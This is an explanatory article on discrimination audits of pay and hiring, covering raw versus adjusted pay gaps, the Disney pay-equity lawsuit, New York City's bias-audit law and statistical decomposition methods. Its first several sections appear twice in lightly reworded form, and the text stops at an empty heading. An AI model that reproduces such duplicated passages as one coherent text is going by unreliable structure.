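# AI systems that audit for discrimination, and how they fail

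## What it means to use a model to look for discrimination

A discrimination audit compares how an organisation's decisions affect different groups, such as women and men, to check whether unequal treatment caused any difference. Employers, regulators, litigants and AI developers use statistical and AI models to make that comparison. A model may analyse a payroll file, a hiring tool's record of which applicants advanced, or another AI system's answers. It usually returns a number or a short verdict, which people then treat as a finding about fairness.

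Pay is the most familiar case. Suppose an employer loads its payroll into PayAnalytics, a commercial pay-equity program, and finds that women in one category of workers earn on average 10% less than men. When the program compares women and men with similar seniority and experience, the difference shrinks to 1%. This example comes from the vendor's customer guide, which says the employer can now "demonstrate that most of the difference stems from legitimate, gender-neutral criteria".

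The 10% is the raw gap, the difference in average pay between two groups before the analyst holds anything constant. The 1% is the adjusted gap, which remains after a model holds chosen variables constant. The other nine percentage points disappear because the men in the payroll file have more seniority and experience. The calculation has no data on whether the women had the same chance to gain either.

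A company's adjusted and unadjusted pay ratios can differ widely. Disney's *Pay Ratio Dashboard* for the 2025 financial year puts women's base pay in the United States at 99.7% of men's after controls for role, experience and location, and at 92.3% when comparing medians without those controls. For Black employees compared with white employees, the figures are 100.0% and 84.6%. Disney calls the adjusted ratios "more meaningful" because role, experience and location help to determine pay. Mastercard reports for the same year that it pays women $1.00 for every $1.00 it pays men in the same country, job family and career level.

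### Deciding and auditing

A model can be used to make decisions, such as setting a salary, ranking applicants or turning down a loan, or to check such decisions for discrimination. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, has separate terms for deciding and auditing. It calls software that scores or screens candidates an "automated employment decision tool" and forbids employers to use one unless an independent auditor has carried out a "bias audit" of it within the past year. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules specify a minimum set of statistics for that audit but leave open whether it covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

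The same model can be used to set pay or to audit it. *Measuring Pay Equity*, guidance from the California Commission on the Status of Women and Girls, gives a deliberately simple formula in which predicted pay is $30,000, plus $2,000 times tenure, plus $10,000 times a performance score. Someone with a tenure of five and a score of three has a predicted pay of $70,000. An employer could use the formula to decide what to pay people, or could audit by comparing the $70,000 with a woman's actual salary of $64,000 and asking what explains the $6,000 difference. Some products do both, such as the program in PayAnalytics' *Interpreting pay gaps*, which measures the gap and can also suggest raises.

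When a model used to make hiring or pay decisions is wrong, a particular person loses a job or part of a salary. A mistake by an auditing model doesn't change anyone's pay that day, but it affects whether the employer raises salaries, a regulator keeps asking questions, or a lawyer takes the case. The law sometimes requires employers to act on the result. Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) on pay transparency, an employer that neither justifies nor remedies a large enough pay gap must carry out a formal review with workers' representatives. But *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the New York law imposes no obligation on an employer whose audit finds a disparity.

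### Three kinds of tool

Pay-equity software starts from a payroll file that lists each employee's salary, gender, and whatever else the employer records about the job and the person. It fits a regression, an equation that estimates how much each recorded characteristic, including gender, adds to pay. The coefficient on gender is the adjusted gap. Analysts usually use the logarithm of pay, so that the coefficient is approximately a percentage difference. A coefficient of −0.05 means that women earn 4.88% less than men who match them on everything else in the equation. Human resources departments, their lawyers, and economists on either side of a lawsuit use these tools.

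Holding other factors constant can shrink or widen a measured pay gap. David Neumark, a labour economist and expert for women suing Disney, illustrates this with two imaginary employees in *Expert Report of David Neumark* (2023). If Sue earns less than John but has less education, education may account for the whole difference. If Sue earns the same as John but has more education, she is underpaid even though the raw gap is zero.

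Tests of hiring systems need much less data, only how many people from each group applied and how many advanced. In a worked example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 male applicants advance, as do 40 of 100 female applicants. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and dividing the lower by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.8. This is exactly the threshold of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb by which US federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Where a tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no answers, auditors following the New York rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. The same arithmetic works for loan approvals.

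An impact ratio holds nothing constant, so it resembles the raw pay gap more than the adjusted one. It is also easy to automate. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their firm, Eticas.ai, built to produce the statistics the New York law requires. The law is aimed at employers, but companies that sell hiring tools also commission audits.

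Language models are the newest and least standardised of these tools. They can read job advertisements or performance reviews and flag wording that treats groups differently. An AI agent can take a dataset and an instruction, then choose and run the statistical analysis itself. A language model can also act as an AI judge that scores another system's outputs for bias. The input is text or data plus a prompt, and the output may be a label, a score or a written report. The users are mostly AI developers and researchers, along with analysts who would otherwise write the code by hand.

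A language model can be either the subject of an audit or the auditor, and the two roles are easy to confuse. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) observes that prominent audits of language-model decisions concentrate on consequential settings such as hiring and child protection. In those audits the model is being examined, whereas an AI judge does the examining and may have biases of its own.

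### What the tools are looking for

A regression does not output a finding of discrimination, because discrimination is a legal conclusion. The European Union directive distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination occurs when an employer treats one person less favourably, on grounds of sex, than it treats, has treated or would treat another in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule, criterion or practice puts people of one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means of achieving that aim are appropriate and necessary. Indirect discrimination resembles "disparate impact" in US law, which the New York hiring audits measure.

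Until October 2017, Disney asked job candidates about their previous pay. The practice appears neutral, but a manager who matched every candidate's last salary would carry forward any discrimination by previous employers. In the Disney case, Neumark estimated that women hired in California between 2015 and October 2017 started on 4.36% less than similarly situated men. For those hired afterwards, the estimated gap was 1.3%, too small to distinguish from chance. He reads the drop as consistent with previous pay having influenced starting pay.

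An adjusted gap comes closest to a test for direct discrimination, because it tries to compare people in comparable situations. It is a weaker guide to indirect discrimination, because the model may control for the criterion that causes the disadvantage. Neither kind of gap proves wrongdoing, since the directive lets employers pay people differently for equal work on objective, gender-neutral and bias-free grounds, such as performance and competence.

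### False clearances and false alarms

An audit can be wrong in two ways. It can raise a false alarm, reporting discrimination where there is none, as when the model lacks a legitimate factor that explains the difference. It can also give a false clearance by missing discrimination that exists. Even a correctly calculated company-wide average can miss it if underpaid women in one division are offset by well-paid women in another.

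It is often hard to tell afterwards which of the two happened. The lawsuit against Disney began in 2019 and was still pending in September 2022, when Disney's *Pay Ratio Dashboard* (2022) reported that women in its US workforce earned 99.4% of what men earned, after adjustment. Disney cited that review in response to the suit, according to McGraw Hill's *Disney Settles Pay Discrimination Lawsuit* (2024). Using the company's own records, Neumark found that women earned 2.01% less than similarly situated men, or about $2,766 a year. The gap was 0.81% when he compared people doing substantially similar work, the narrower comparison he understood California's Equal Pay Act to require.

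These figures do not flatly contradict each other. The dashboard covers nearly all US employees in 2022, whereas Neumark studied full-time, non-union Californian staff below vice president from 2015 to 2022. The gaps, 0.6% and 0.81%, are also close. Disney presented its figure as near-parity, while the plaintiffs presented theirs as evidence of discrimination because a gap that large would appear less than once in a thousand times if gender had no effect on pay. New England Biz Law Update's *Disney to pay $43.25M in gender pay equity settlement* (2025) reports that the parties settled for that amount and that a judge gave final approval in September 2025. According to ESG Dive, Disney maintained throughout that its practices were lawful. Because no trial verdict resolved the competing analyses, it would be wrong to say that the dashboard falsely cleared Disney.

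Disney did examine the unfavourable analysis thoroughly, however. It argued in a court filing that Neumark had failed to identify employees doing substantially similar work, which made his results "irrelevant and unreliable". One of its lawyers called the alleged gap "simply false", Lincoln Daily News reported. A false alarm tends to come to light in this way because it threatens someone who has the money, data and motive to find the flaw.

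The people harmed by a false clearance don't know about it. They rarely see their colleagues' salaries, and the European Union directive gives this secrecy as a reason why pay discrimination "can go undetected". LaRonda Rasmussen sued Disney after learning that six men with her job title earned substantially more, according to Claims Journal's *Disney Settles Suit Over Women’s Pay for $43 Million* (2024). A rejected job applicant has even less information, because they have no colleagues to ask.

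New York City tried to solve this by making audits public. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. The missing reports do not prove that anyone broke the law, because employers decide whether their tools fall under it, and some may run an audit without publishing it. Enforcement depends on complaints from job seekers, who are unlikely to know they have grounds to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

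### Who pays, and for what

The party that ordered the audit is most often the employer, which may want to find and fix a problem, comply with a law, reassure staff and investors, or prepare a defence. The law firm Lewis Silkin says an adjusted pay gap may let a company show that its pay gaps are "not driven by discrimination", or may help to identify issues. An employer that hoped to show its gaps were not driven by discrimination, and got that result, has little reason to pay for a second analysis.

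Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people working in the New York audit trade for *Auditing Work* and found that clients treat bad results differently from good ones. One auditor compared the process to the stages of grief, beginning with denial: "we must have given you the wrong data". Some clients shared little data until a first result looked bad, then shared everything. None of this is dishonest, and bad data does sometimes produce a bad result. But it sometimes produces a good result too, so if people look for errors only after bad results, the errors they miss will tend to be ones that clear the system.

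Auditors can have conflicts of interest. Many of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed already had a relationship with the companies they were auditing, and two worried that the fee might compromise their independence. Another said an auditor could not be expected to serve the needs of both the job candidate and the company. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 published New York audits. They found one auditor that declares whether tools "passed" its standards, but no published case of it failing a tool. I would not read much into that alone, since clients whose tools fail can decline to publish the audit.

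## What it means to use a model to look for discrimination

A discrimination audit compares how an organisation's decisions affect different groups of people, such as women and men, to determine whether unequal treatment explains any difference. Employers, regulators, litigants and AI developers use statistical and AI models to make that comparison. The model's input may be a payroll file, a hiring tool's record of which applicants advanced, or another AI system's answers. The model usually returns a number or a short verdict, which people then treat as a finding about fairness.

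Pay is the most familiar case. The customer guide for PayAnalytics, a commercial pay-equity program, describes an employer where women in one category of workers earn on average 10% less than men. When the program compares women and men with similar seniority and experience, the difference shrinks to 1%. According to the guide, the employer can now "demonstrate that most of the difference stems from legitimate, gender-neutral criteria".

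The 10% is the raw gap, the difference in average pay between two groups before the analyst holds anything constant. The 1% is the adjusted gap, which remains after a model holds chosen variables constant. The other nine points disappear because the men in the payroll file have more seniority and experience. The calculation includes no data on whether women had the same chance to gain either.

At a real company, adjusted and unadjusted pay ratios can differ widely. Disney's *Pay Ratio Dashboard* for the 2025 financial year puts women's base pay in the United States at 99.7% of men's after controlling for role, experience and location, but at 92.3% for unadjusted medians. The corresponding figures for Black employees relative to white employees are 100.0% and 84.6%. Disney calls the adjusted ratios "more meaningful" because role, experience and location help determine pay. For the same year,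 Mastercard reports that it pays women $1.00 for every $1.00 earned by men in the same country, job family and career level.

### Deciding and auditing

A model can make decisions, such as setting a salary, ranking applicants or turning down a loan, or it can audit decisions like these for discrimination. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, has separate terms for deciding and auditing. It calls software that scores or screens candidates an "automated employment decision tool", and it forbids employers to use one unless an independent auditor has carried out a "bias audit" of it within the past year. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules require a minimum set of statistics for the audit but leave open whether it covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

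The same formula can be used to set pay or to audit it. *Measuring Pay Equity*, from the California Commission on the Status of Women and Girls, gives a deliberately simple formula in which predicted pay is $30,000, plus $2,000 times tenure, plus $10,000 times a performance score. A woman with a tenure of five and a score of three has a predicted salary of $70,000. An employer could use the formula to decide her salary, or could audit her actual salary of $64,000 by comparing it with the prediction and asking what explains the $6,000 difference. Some products do both. The program in PayAnalytics' *Interpreting pay gaps* measures the gap and can also suggest raises.

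If a model that makes employment decisions errs, a particular person loses a job or part of a salary. An auditing model's error doesn't immediately change anyone's pay, but it affects whether the employer raises salaries, whether a regulator keeps asking questions, and whether a lawyer takes the case. The law sometimes requires employers to act on the result. Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) on pay transparency, a large enough gap that the employer neither justifies nor remedies leads to a formal review with workers' representatives. However, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the New York law imposes no obligation on an employer whose audit finds a disparity.

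### Three kinds of tool

Pay-equity software starts from a payroll file that lists each employee's salary, gender, and whatever else the employer records about the job and the person. It fits a regression, an equation that estimates how much each recorded characteristic, including gender, adds to pay. The coefficient on gender is the adjusted gap. Analysts usually put pay into the equation as a logarithm, so that the coefficient is an approximate percentage difference. A coefficient of −0.05 means that women earn 4.88% less than men who match them on everything else in the equation. Human resources departments, their lawyers, and economists on either side of a lawsuit use these tools.

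Controlling for factors such as education can narrow or widen a pay gap. *Expert Report of David Neumark* (Neumark, 2023), by a labour economist hired as an expert by women suing Disney, illustrates this with two imaginary employees. If Sue earns less than John but also has less education, education may account for the whole difference. If Sue earns the same as John but has more education, she is underpaid even though the raw gap is zero.

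Tests of hiring systems need much less data, only the number of people from each group who applied and the number who advanced. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and dividing the lower by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.8. This is exactly the threshold of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb by which US federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. For tools that give scores instead of yes-or-no answers, the New York rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. The same arithmetic works for loan approvals.

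An impact ratio does not control for other factors, so it resembles the raw gap in pay more than the adjusted one. It is also easy to automate. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software their firm, Eticas.ai, built to produce the statistics the New York law requires. The law is aimed at employers, though companies that sell hiring tools also commission audits.

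Language models are the newest and least standardised of these instruments. A language model can read job advertisements or performance reviews and flag wording that treats groups differently. It can also serve as an AI judge, scoring another system's outputs for bias. An AI agent can choose and run the statistical analysis itself when given a dataset and an instruction. The input is text or data plus a prompt, and the output may be a label, a score or a written report. The users are mostly AI developers and researchers, along with analysts who would otherwise write the code themselves.

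A language model can be the subject of an audit or the tool that conducts it, and the two roles are easy to confuse. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) observes that prominent audits of language-model decisions examine consequential settings such as hiring and child protection. In those audits, the model is the subject. An AI judge conducts the audit, and may have biases of its own.

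### What the tools are looking for

Discrimination is a legal conclusion, which a regression does not produce. Under the European Union directive, direct discrimination occurs when an employer treats one person less favourably, on grounds of sex, than it treats, has treated or would treat another in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule, criterion or practice puts people of one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. Indirect discrimination is similar to "disparate impact" in US law, which the New York hiring audits measure.

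In the Disney case, one apparently neutral practice was asking job candidates about their previous pay, which the company did until October 2017. Neumark estimated that women hired in California between 2015 and that date started on 4.36% less than similarly situated men. For those hired afterwards, the estimated gap was 1.3%, not distinguishable from chance, though a subset with fuller records gave a borderline 1.8%. He considers the drop consistent with previous salaries having influenced starting pay. A manager who matched every new hire's last salary would apply the same rule to men and women but still carry forward any discrimination by their previous employers.

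An adjusted gap comes closest to a test for direct discrimination, because it is meant to compare people in comparable situations. It is a weaker guide to indirect discrimination, because the model may hold constant the criterion that causes the harm. Neither kind of gap proves wrongdoing, since the directive lets employers pay people differently for equal work on objective, gender-neutral and bias-free grounds, such as performance and competence.

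### False clearances and false alarms

An audit can report discrimination where there is none (a false alarm) or miss discrimination that exists (a false clearance). A false alarm can occur when the model leaves out a legitimate factor that explains the difference between groups. A false clearance can occur even when the arithmetic is correct. For example, a company-wide average can hide the underpayment of women in one division if women in another division are well paid.

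It is often hard to tell afterwards whether either has happened. In September 2022, while a lawsuit begun in 2019 was pending against the company, Disney's *Pay Ratio Dashboard* (2022) reported that women in its US workforce earned 99.4% of what men earned, after adjustment. Disney cited that review in response to the suit, according to McGraw Hill's *Disney Settles Pay Discrimination Lawsuit* (2024). Neumark used the company's records and found that women earned 2.01% less than similarly situated men, or about $2,766 a year. The gap was 0.81% when he compared only people doing substantially similar work, as he understood California's Equal Pay Act to require.

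These figures do not flatly contradict each other. The gaps, 0.6% and 0.81%, are close, and the dashboard covers nearly all US employees in 2022, whereas Neumark studied full-time, non-union Californian staff below vice president from 2015 to 2022. Disney presented its figure as near-parity, while the plaintiffs presented theirs as evidence of discrimination because a gap that size would occur less than once in a thousand times if gender had no effect on pay. *Disney to pay $43.25M in gender pay equity settlement* (New England Biz Law Update, 2025) reports that the parties settled for that amount and that a judge gave final approval in September 2025. Disney maintained that its practices were lawful, according to ESG Dive. Because there was no trial verdict on the competing analyses, it would be wrong to call the dashboard a false clearance.

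Disney did challenge the unfavourable analysis, however. It argued in a court filing that Neumark had failed to identify employees doing substantially similar work, and that this made his results "irrelevant and unreliable". One of its lawyers called the alleged gap "simply false", Lincoln Daily News reported. False alarms tend to come to light this way because the party they threaten has the money, data and motive to find the flaw.

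The people harmed by a false clearance don't know about it. They rarely see their colleagues' salaries, and the European Union directive gives this lack of transparency as a reason why pay discrimination "can go undetected". LaRonda Rasmussen brought the Disney suit after learning that six men with her job title earned substantially more, according to Claims Journal's *Disney Settles Suit Over Women’s Pay for $43 Million* (2024). A rejected job applicant has even less information, with no colleagues to ask.

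New York City tried to solve this by making audits public. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. The missing reports do not prove that anyone broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it. An employer may also run an audit and keep the result to itself. Enforcement depends on complaints from job seekers, who are unlikely to know they have grounds to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

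### Who pays, and for what

The party that orders the audit is most often the employer, which may want to find and fix a problem, comply with a law, reassure staff and investors, or prepare a defence. The law firm Lewis Silkin mentions two of these uses, saying that an adjusted gap may let a company show that its pay gaps are "not driven by discrimination" or may help to identify issues. An employer that hoped to show this and got the result it wanted has little reason to pay someone else to check it.

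*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) describes how clients react to bad audit results, based on interviews with 16 people working in the New York audit trade. One auditor compared the process to the stages of grief, beginning with denial, when clients say "we must have given you the wrong data". Some clients shared little data until a first result looked bad, and then shared everything. Clients who react this way may be honest, and bad data does sometimes cause a bad result. But it can also cause a good one, and if people look for errors only after bad results, the errors that remain will tend to make systems look fairer than they are.

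Auditors have interests of their own. Many of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed already had a relationship with the companies they were auditing, and two thought the fee might make it difficult to be independent. Another did not think it was the auditor's job to satisfy the job candidate's needs as well as the enterprise's. Gerchick and colleagues, who collected 116 published New York audits, found one auditor that declares whether tools "passed" its standards, but no published case in which it had recorded a failure. That alone proves little, since clients who fail can decline to publish. Clients do publish some unflattering results, and 53% of the audits in the collection contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

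Employers have one selfish reason to distrust a clean result, because their liability for a real gap keeps growing while it goes undetected. But that cost is distant and uncertain, and publishing an audit can make it arrive sooner. An employer may sensibly prefer not to know whether it has a gap, since Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for ignoring the New York law at $547,500 a year and point out that a discrimination suit can cost far more.

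Other parties order audits for different reasons. Vendors of hiring tools want something to show customers, and AI developers want to catch faults before release and have a presentable score afterwards. Legislators want a check that does not require a large staff of inspectors. Claimants want proof of a gap, so an expert working for them has as little reason to look for errors in a large gap as an employer has in a small one. The Disney settlement covered the choice of model. According to the law firm Cohen Milstein's website, the company agreed to retain experts to address "significant pay differences", and they are to use a model that the women's lawyers commissioned.

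## How a pay-gap model splits a gap into explained and unexplained parts

Two competent analysts can hold the same variables constant in the same payroll file and still report different adjusted gaps. Sometimes one of them has made a mistake, but often they have measured different things and called both the adjusted gap. The choice of model is therefore worth arguing about, as the parties in the Disney case evidently thought when they wrote it into their settlement.

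The standard method is the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. Evelyn Kitagawa introduced the principle in demography in 1955, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder applied it to wages in 1973. The method splits the raw gap into an explained part, which arises because men and women differ in characteristics such as experience, and an unexplained part, called the adjusted gap, which arises because they earn different amounts for the same characteristics. The unexplained part may come from discrimination, but it also includes the effect of any omitted variable.

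### The arithmetic

The analyst fits one pay equation to the men and another to the women. Each equation contains a starting salary and a return for every characteristic, meaning the extra pay that goes with one more unit of it. A fitted regression line passes through the averages of its data, so each group's mean pay equals its average characteristics multiplied by its returns:

mean pay of men = Xm × Bm

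mean pay of women = Xf × Bf

Xm and Xf are the average characteristics of men and women, and Bm and Bf are the returns in the men's and women's equations. With several characteristics, each symbol is a list, and "×" means multiplying the lists item by item and adding the results. The lists of returns include the starting salary, which is treated as the return to a characteristic that equals 1 for everyone.

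The raw gap is therefore XmBm − XfBf. Now add and subtract XfBm, which is what women would earn on average if they kept their own characteristics and the employer paid them on the men's scale. Rearranging gives:

mean pay of men − mean pay of women = (Xm − Xf)Bm + Xf(Bm − Bf)

The explained part, (Xm − Xf)Bm, is the difference between men's and women's characteristics, multiplied by the men's returns to those characteristics. The unexplained part, Xf(Bm − Bf), is the difference between men's and women's returns, multiplied by the women's characteristics.

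Suppose everyone at a company starts on 40,000. Men gain 3,000 for each year of experience and have 10 years on average, while women gain 2,000 and have 6. So men average 70,000 and women 52,000, a raw gap of 18,000. The men's four extra years are worth 3,000 each on the men's scale, so experience explains 12,000 of the gap. The other 6,000 is unexplained, because a woman with six years of experience would earn 58,000 on the men's scale but earns 52,000.

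The algebra works equally well if the analyst instead adds and subtracts XmBf, the average pay of men on the women's scale. The men's four extra years are then worth only 2,000 each, so experience explains 8,000 of the gap and leaves 10,000 unexplained. The explained share falls from 67% to 44% on the same data. The two answers differ by 4,000, which is the men's four extra years times the extra 1,000 they get for each. This amount arises only because men have both more experience and a better rate for it, so it doesn't naturally belong to either the explained or the unexplained part.

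### Whose pay scale counts as normal

The reference group is the group whose returns the analyst uses. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (Flachaire and Picard, 2025) shows that the main proposals for a reference are all mixtures of men's and women's returns, and that each implies a view of what people would earn in a fair market. An analyst who uses men's returns treats the gap as pure discrimination against women, and one who uses women's returns treats it as pure favouritism towards men.

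Several economists have proposed mixing the two pay scales. Cordelia Reimers took the midpoint, which explains 10,000 of the gap in the example, and Jeremiah Cotton weighted the scales by the numbers of men and women. In 1988 David Neumark, later the women's expert in the Disney case, proposed setting the mix by the share of men in each type of job. He theorized that employers can underpay women and overpay men at the same time.

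If every woman earns the same percentage less than a comparable man, Neumark's mixture estimates the gap as that percentage multiplied by (1 − R²), where R² measures, from 0 to 1, how well the control variables separate men from women. With an R² of 0.4, a true gap of 10% comes out as 6%. Flachaire and Picard give the deliberately exaggerated example of hair length, which helps to predict gender but has nothing to do with pay. Adding it to the controls pushes Neumark's estimate towards zero but doesn't change the gap measured on the men's or the women's scale. When the true gap varies between workers, Neumark's mixture can also give a larger figure than either of those scales. Flachaire and Picard advise anyone who uses the mixture to publish the R² as well.

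The choice of reference can change which sex appears to be underpaid. If women in the example started on 48,000 while men still started on 40,000, women would average 60,000. On the men's scale a woman with six years' experience would earn 58,000, so women come out 2,000 ahead. On the women's scale a man with ten years' experience would earn 68,000, so men come out 2,000 ahead. The results differ because women earn more than equally experienced men up to the eighth year and less after it. An auditor who averaged the two results would report no unexplained gap.

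In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals in real data. They divided census records of American full-time workers by state and industry and compared earnings by sex, race and place of birth. In 35 of 217 comparisons, switching the reference group reversed the sign of the explained or the unexplained part. A more flexible model built from decision trees still produced 29 reversals. In 139 separate samples of hospital patients, linear regression produced 27 reversals, while a pretrained transformer, which is more flexible, produced 76.

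These counts are less alarming for a pay auditor than they sound. Only 11 of the 35 reversals affected the unexplained part, and only three of those had at least one estimate that differed significantly from zero at the 5% level. But an analyst can't tell whether a particular payroll is one of the bad cases without running the calculation both ways, which Quintero and colleagues recommend. Many published studies report only one direction and don't explain the choice.

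### One equation with a gender indicator

Much pay-equity software uses a simpler method, a single regression in which the coefficient on a gender indicator is the adjusted gap. In this regression, experience has the same effect on everyone's pay, and every woman has the same shortfall.

Neither is true in the original example, where both sexes start on 40,000 and the shortfall grows by 1,000 a year, reaching 10,000 after ten years. If the company has equal numbers of men and women, and experience varies equally within each group, the regression gives a return of 2,500 and a gap of 8,000. With three men for every woman, the return becomes 2,750 and the gap 7,000. The company could therefore shrink its adjusted gap by hiring more men like the ones it has, without changing anyone's pay.

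An analyst can repair this by letting every return differ by gender, which turns the single equation back into the full decomposition. The best evidence on how much this matters in practice comes from Strittmatter and Wunsch (2021), *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data*, which uses a compulsory Swiss earnings survey of 1.7 million employees, almost a third of the country's total. With the same people and the same controls, the single indicator gave unexplained gaps 8–18% higher than the decomposition on the men's scale, so a gap of 7% would come out at around 8%.

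### Are there comparable men at all?

Both kinds of regression produce a figure even for women who have no male counterpart. If every man at the company has at least eight years of experience, the payroll file doesn't show what a man with six years would earn, so the regression extends the men's line down to six years. The result depends on the assumption that the line stays straight below eight years, which the payroll data can't test.

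Statisticians call the presence of comparable people "overlap". Strittmatter and Wunsch checked for it by adding characteristics one at a time, starting with the best predictors of men's pay. When they matched only on management position, education and age, practically every woman had a comparable man. When they matched on the ten most important characteristics, 55% of women in the private sector and 32% in the public sector had no comparable man. With every recorded characteristic, the figures were 89% and 70%. A large part of the reason is that men and women in Switzerland often do different jobs. In the private sector, 23% of women but only 3% of men worked in occupations that were more than three-quarters female.

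Each added control makes the comparison stricter but leaves fewer people to compare. *Gender gap in the desired wages* (2025) uses administrative records in which some groups contain no women, partly because older women are virtually absent from certain occupations. The analysis gives the men the same mix of characteristics as the women before comparing them.

The usual alternative to extending the line is trimming, which means dropping people who lack a counterpart. Flachaire and Picard point out that trimming amounts to assuming that no discrimination exists among the people dropped, unless the analyst openly redefines the population. Strittmatter and Wunsch write that "we know nothing about possible inequalities in pay" for the women without comparable men. In the Swiss public sector, keeping only women with a fully comparable man, and the men who match them, lowers the raw gap from 13.9%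 to 4.5% before any model adjustment.

Neumark's mixture avoids both problems because it never relies heavily on a scarce group. In a job with almost no men, the reference is close to what the women already earn. Flachaire and Picard count this stability as an advantage, and statistically it is one. But it weakens an audit, because a woman in a nearly all-female job will show almost no shortfall whatever her employer does.

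### Matching

Matching does not use a pay equation. In exact matching, the analyst sorts employees into cells of people who share every chosen characteristic, compares each woman's pay with the average for the men in her cell, and averages the differences over all the women. The analyst does not have to assume that a year of experience adds the same amount to pay in accounting as in sales. Because it always compares women's pay with what comparable men earn, matching estimates the same quantity as a decomposition on the men's scale.

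Exact matching on many characteristics requires a lot of data. Matching 1.1 million employees in the Swiss private sector on every characteristic took 844,100 cells. Analysts often match on a propensity score instead, which is the predicted probability that a person with given characteristics is a woman. This reduces a long list of characteristics to one number, but a man and a woman with the same score may still hold quite different jobs. Strittmatter and Wunsch recommend matching exactly on the few characteristics that matter most for pay, then matching on the propensity score within each cell.

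### Double machine learning

Double machine learning adjusts for all the controls at once, as regression does, but can replace the straight lines with decision trees, neural networks or other flexible models. Ahrens, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Averaging and Double Machine Learning*, set out a common version. Applied to a payroll, it works as follows:

1. Divide the employees at random into, say, ten groups, and set one group aside.
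2. Using the other nine, train one model to predict pay and another to predict gender, both from the control variables alone.
3. For each person in the group set aside, subtract predicted pay from actual pay, and the predicted probability of being a woman from the actual value, 1 or 0.
4. Repeat until every group has had its turn.
5. Fit a line that relates the pay differences to the gender differences. Its slope is the adjusted gap.

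The method is called "double" because it predicts both pay and gender. If it predicted only pay, a model that selects its own controls would tend to discard those that closely track gender, and the gender coefficient would then pick up their effect. With both predictions, small errors in either have little effect on the slope. Setting a group aside keeps the models from fitting the quirks of the people whose pay they will predict.

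Large mistakes can still change the result. Ahrens and colleagues used the method to compare citations of economics papers by women and by men, holding constant the year and the text of the abstract. They estimated that papers with only female authors received between 4.7% and 10.6% fewer citations, depending on which machine-learning model made the predictions. The estimates from boosted decision trees also varied noticeably when only the random division into groups changed. Combining all the models, with more weight on those that predicted better, gave a steadier estimate of about 7%. An employer that sees only one model's estimate can't tell where that estimate falls in such a range.

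Flexible models do not settle which reference group to use either. The slope in step 5 averages the gaps for different kinds of worker, and Flachaire and Picard show that each kind gets a weight of p(1 − p) per person, where p is its share of men. The weight is 0.25 in an evenly mixed job and 0.0475, about a fifth as much, in a job that is 95% female, so the slope will barely reflect underpayment concentrated in women's jobs. In one workforce they invented, the gap is 0.13 on the men's scale and 0.21 on the women's, but the slope is 0.81.

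Flachaire and Picard solve this by fixing the reference first and then choosing a version of double machine learning to suit it. In their simulations, a version that didn't suit the reference gave confidence intervals that narrowed around a slightly wrong number as the sample grew.

### What the choices changed in Switzerland

Strittmatter and Wunsch produced 180 estimates of the unexplained gap, all using the same recorded characteristics. They combined five definitions of comparability, six estimators and three levels of flexibility in each of two sectors. Their benchmark, the standard decomposition with no check for overlap, gave an unexplained gap of 7.7% in the private sector, where the raw gap was 18.6%, and 6.4% in the public sector.

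Restricting the analysis to comparable men and women and making the pay equation more flexible, for instance by letting the return to education differ between occupations, lowered the unexplained gap by up to 39%. Matching estimates were up to 50% below the benchmark. The combination the two economists recommend gave an unexplained gap of 6.0% in the private sector and 3.2% in the public sector, 23% and 50% below the benchmark. It required dropping 39% of private-sector women and 20% of public-sector women.

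When a machine-learning algorithm chose the controls from a list of several hundred terms, most estimates were surprisingly close to those that used the whole list. Strittmatter and Wunsch expect machine learning to help more in smaller samples, which most employers have.

The Swiss percentages may not hold in other countries. Earlier research cited in the Swiss study found that matching lowered the unexplained gap by up to 29% in the United Kingdom. Among highly educated Americans, matching lowered it by 18% for white women and 92% for Hispanic women, with no strong change for Black women. Studies in Peru and Poland, which used few controls, found that matching made little difference. The lowest estimate is also not necessarily the best measure of discrimination, because the Swiss controls include management position, and discrimination may have affected who holds those positions.

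### Mistakes and different questions

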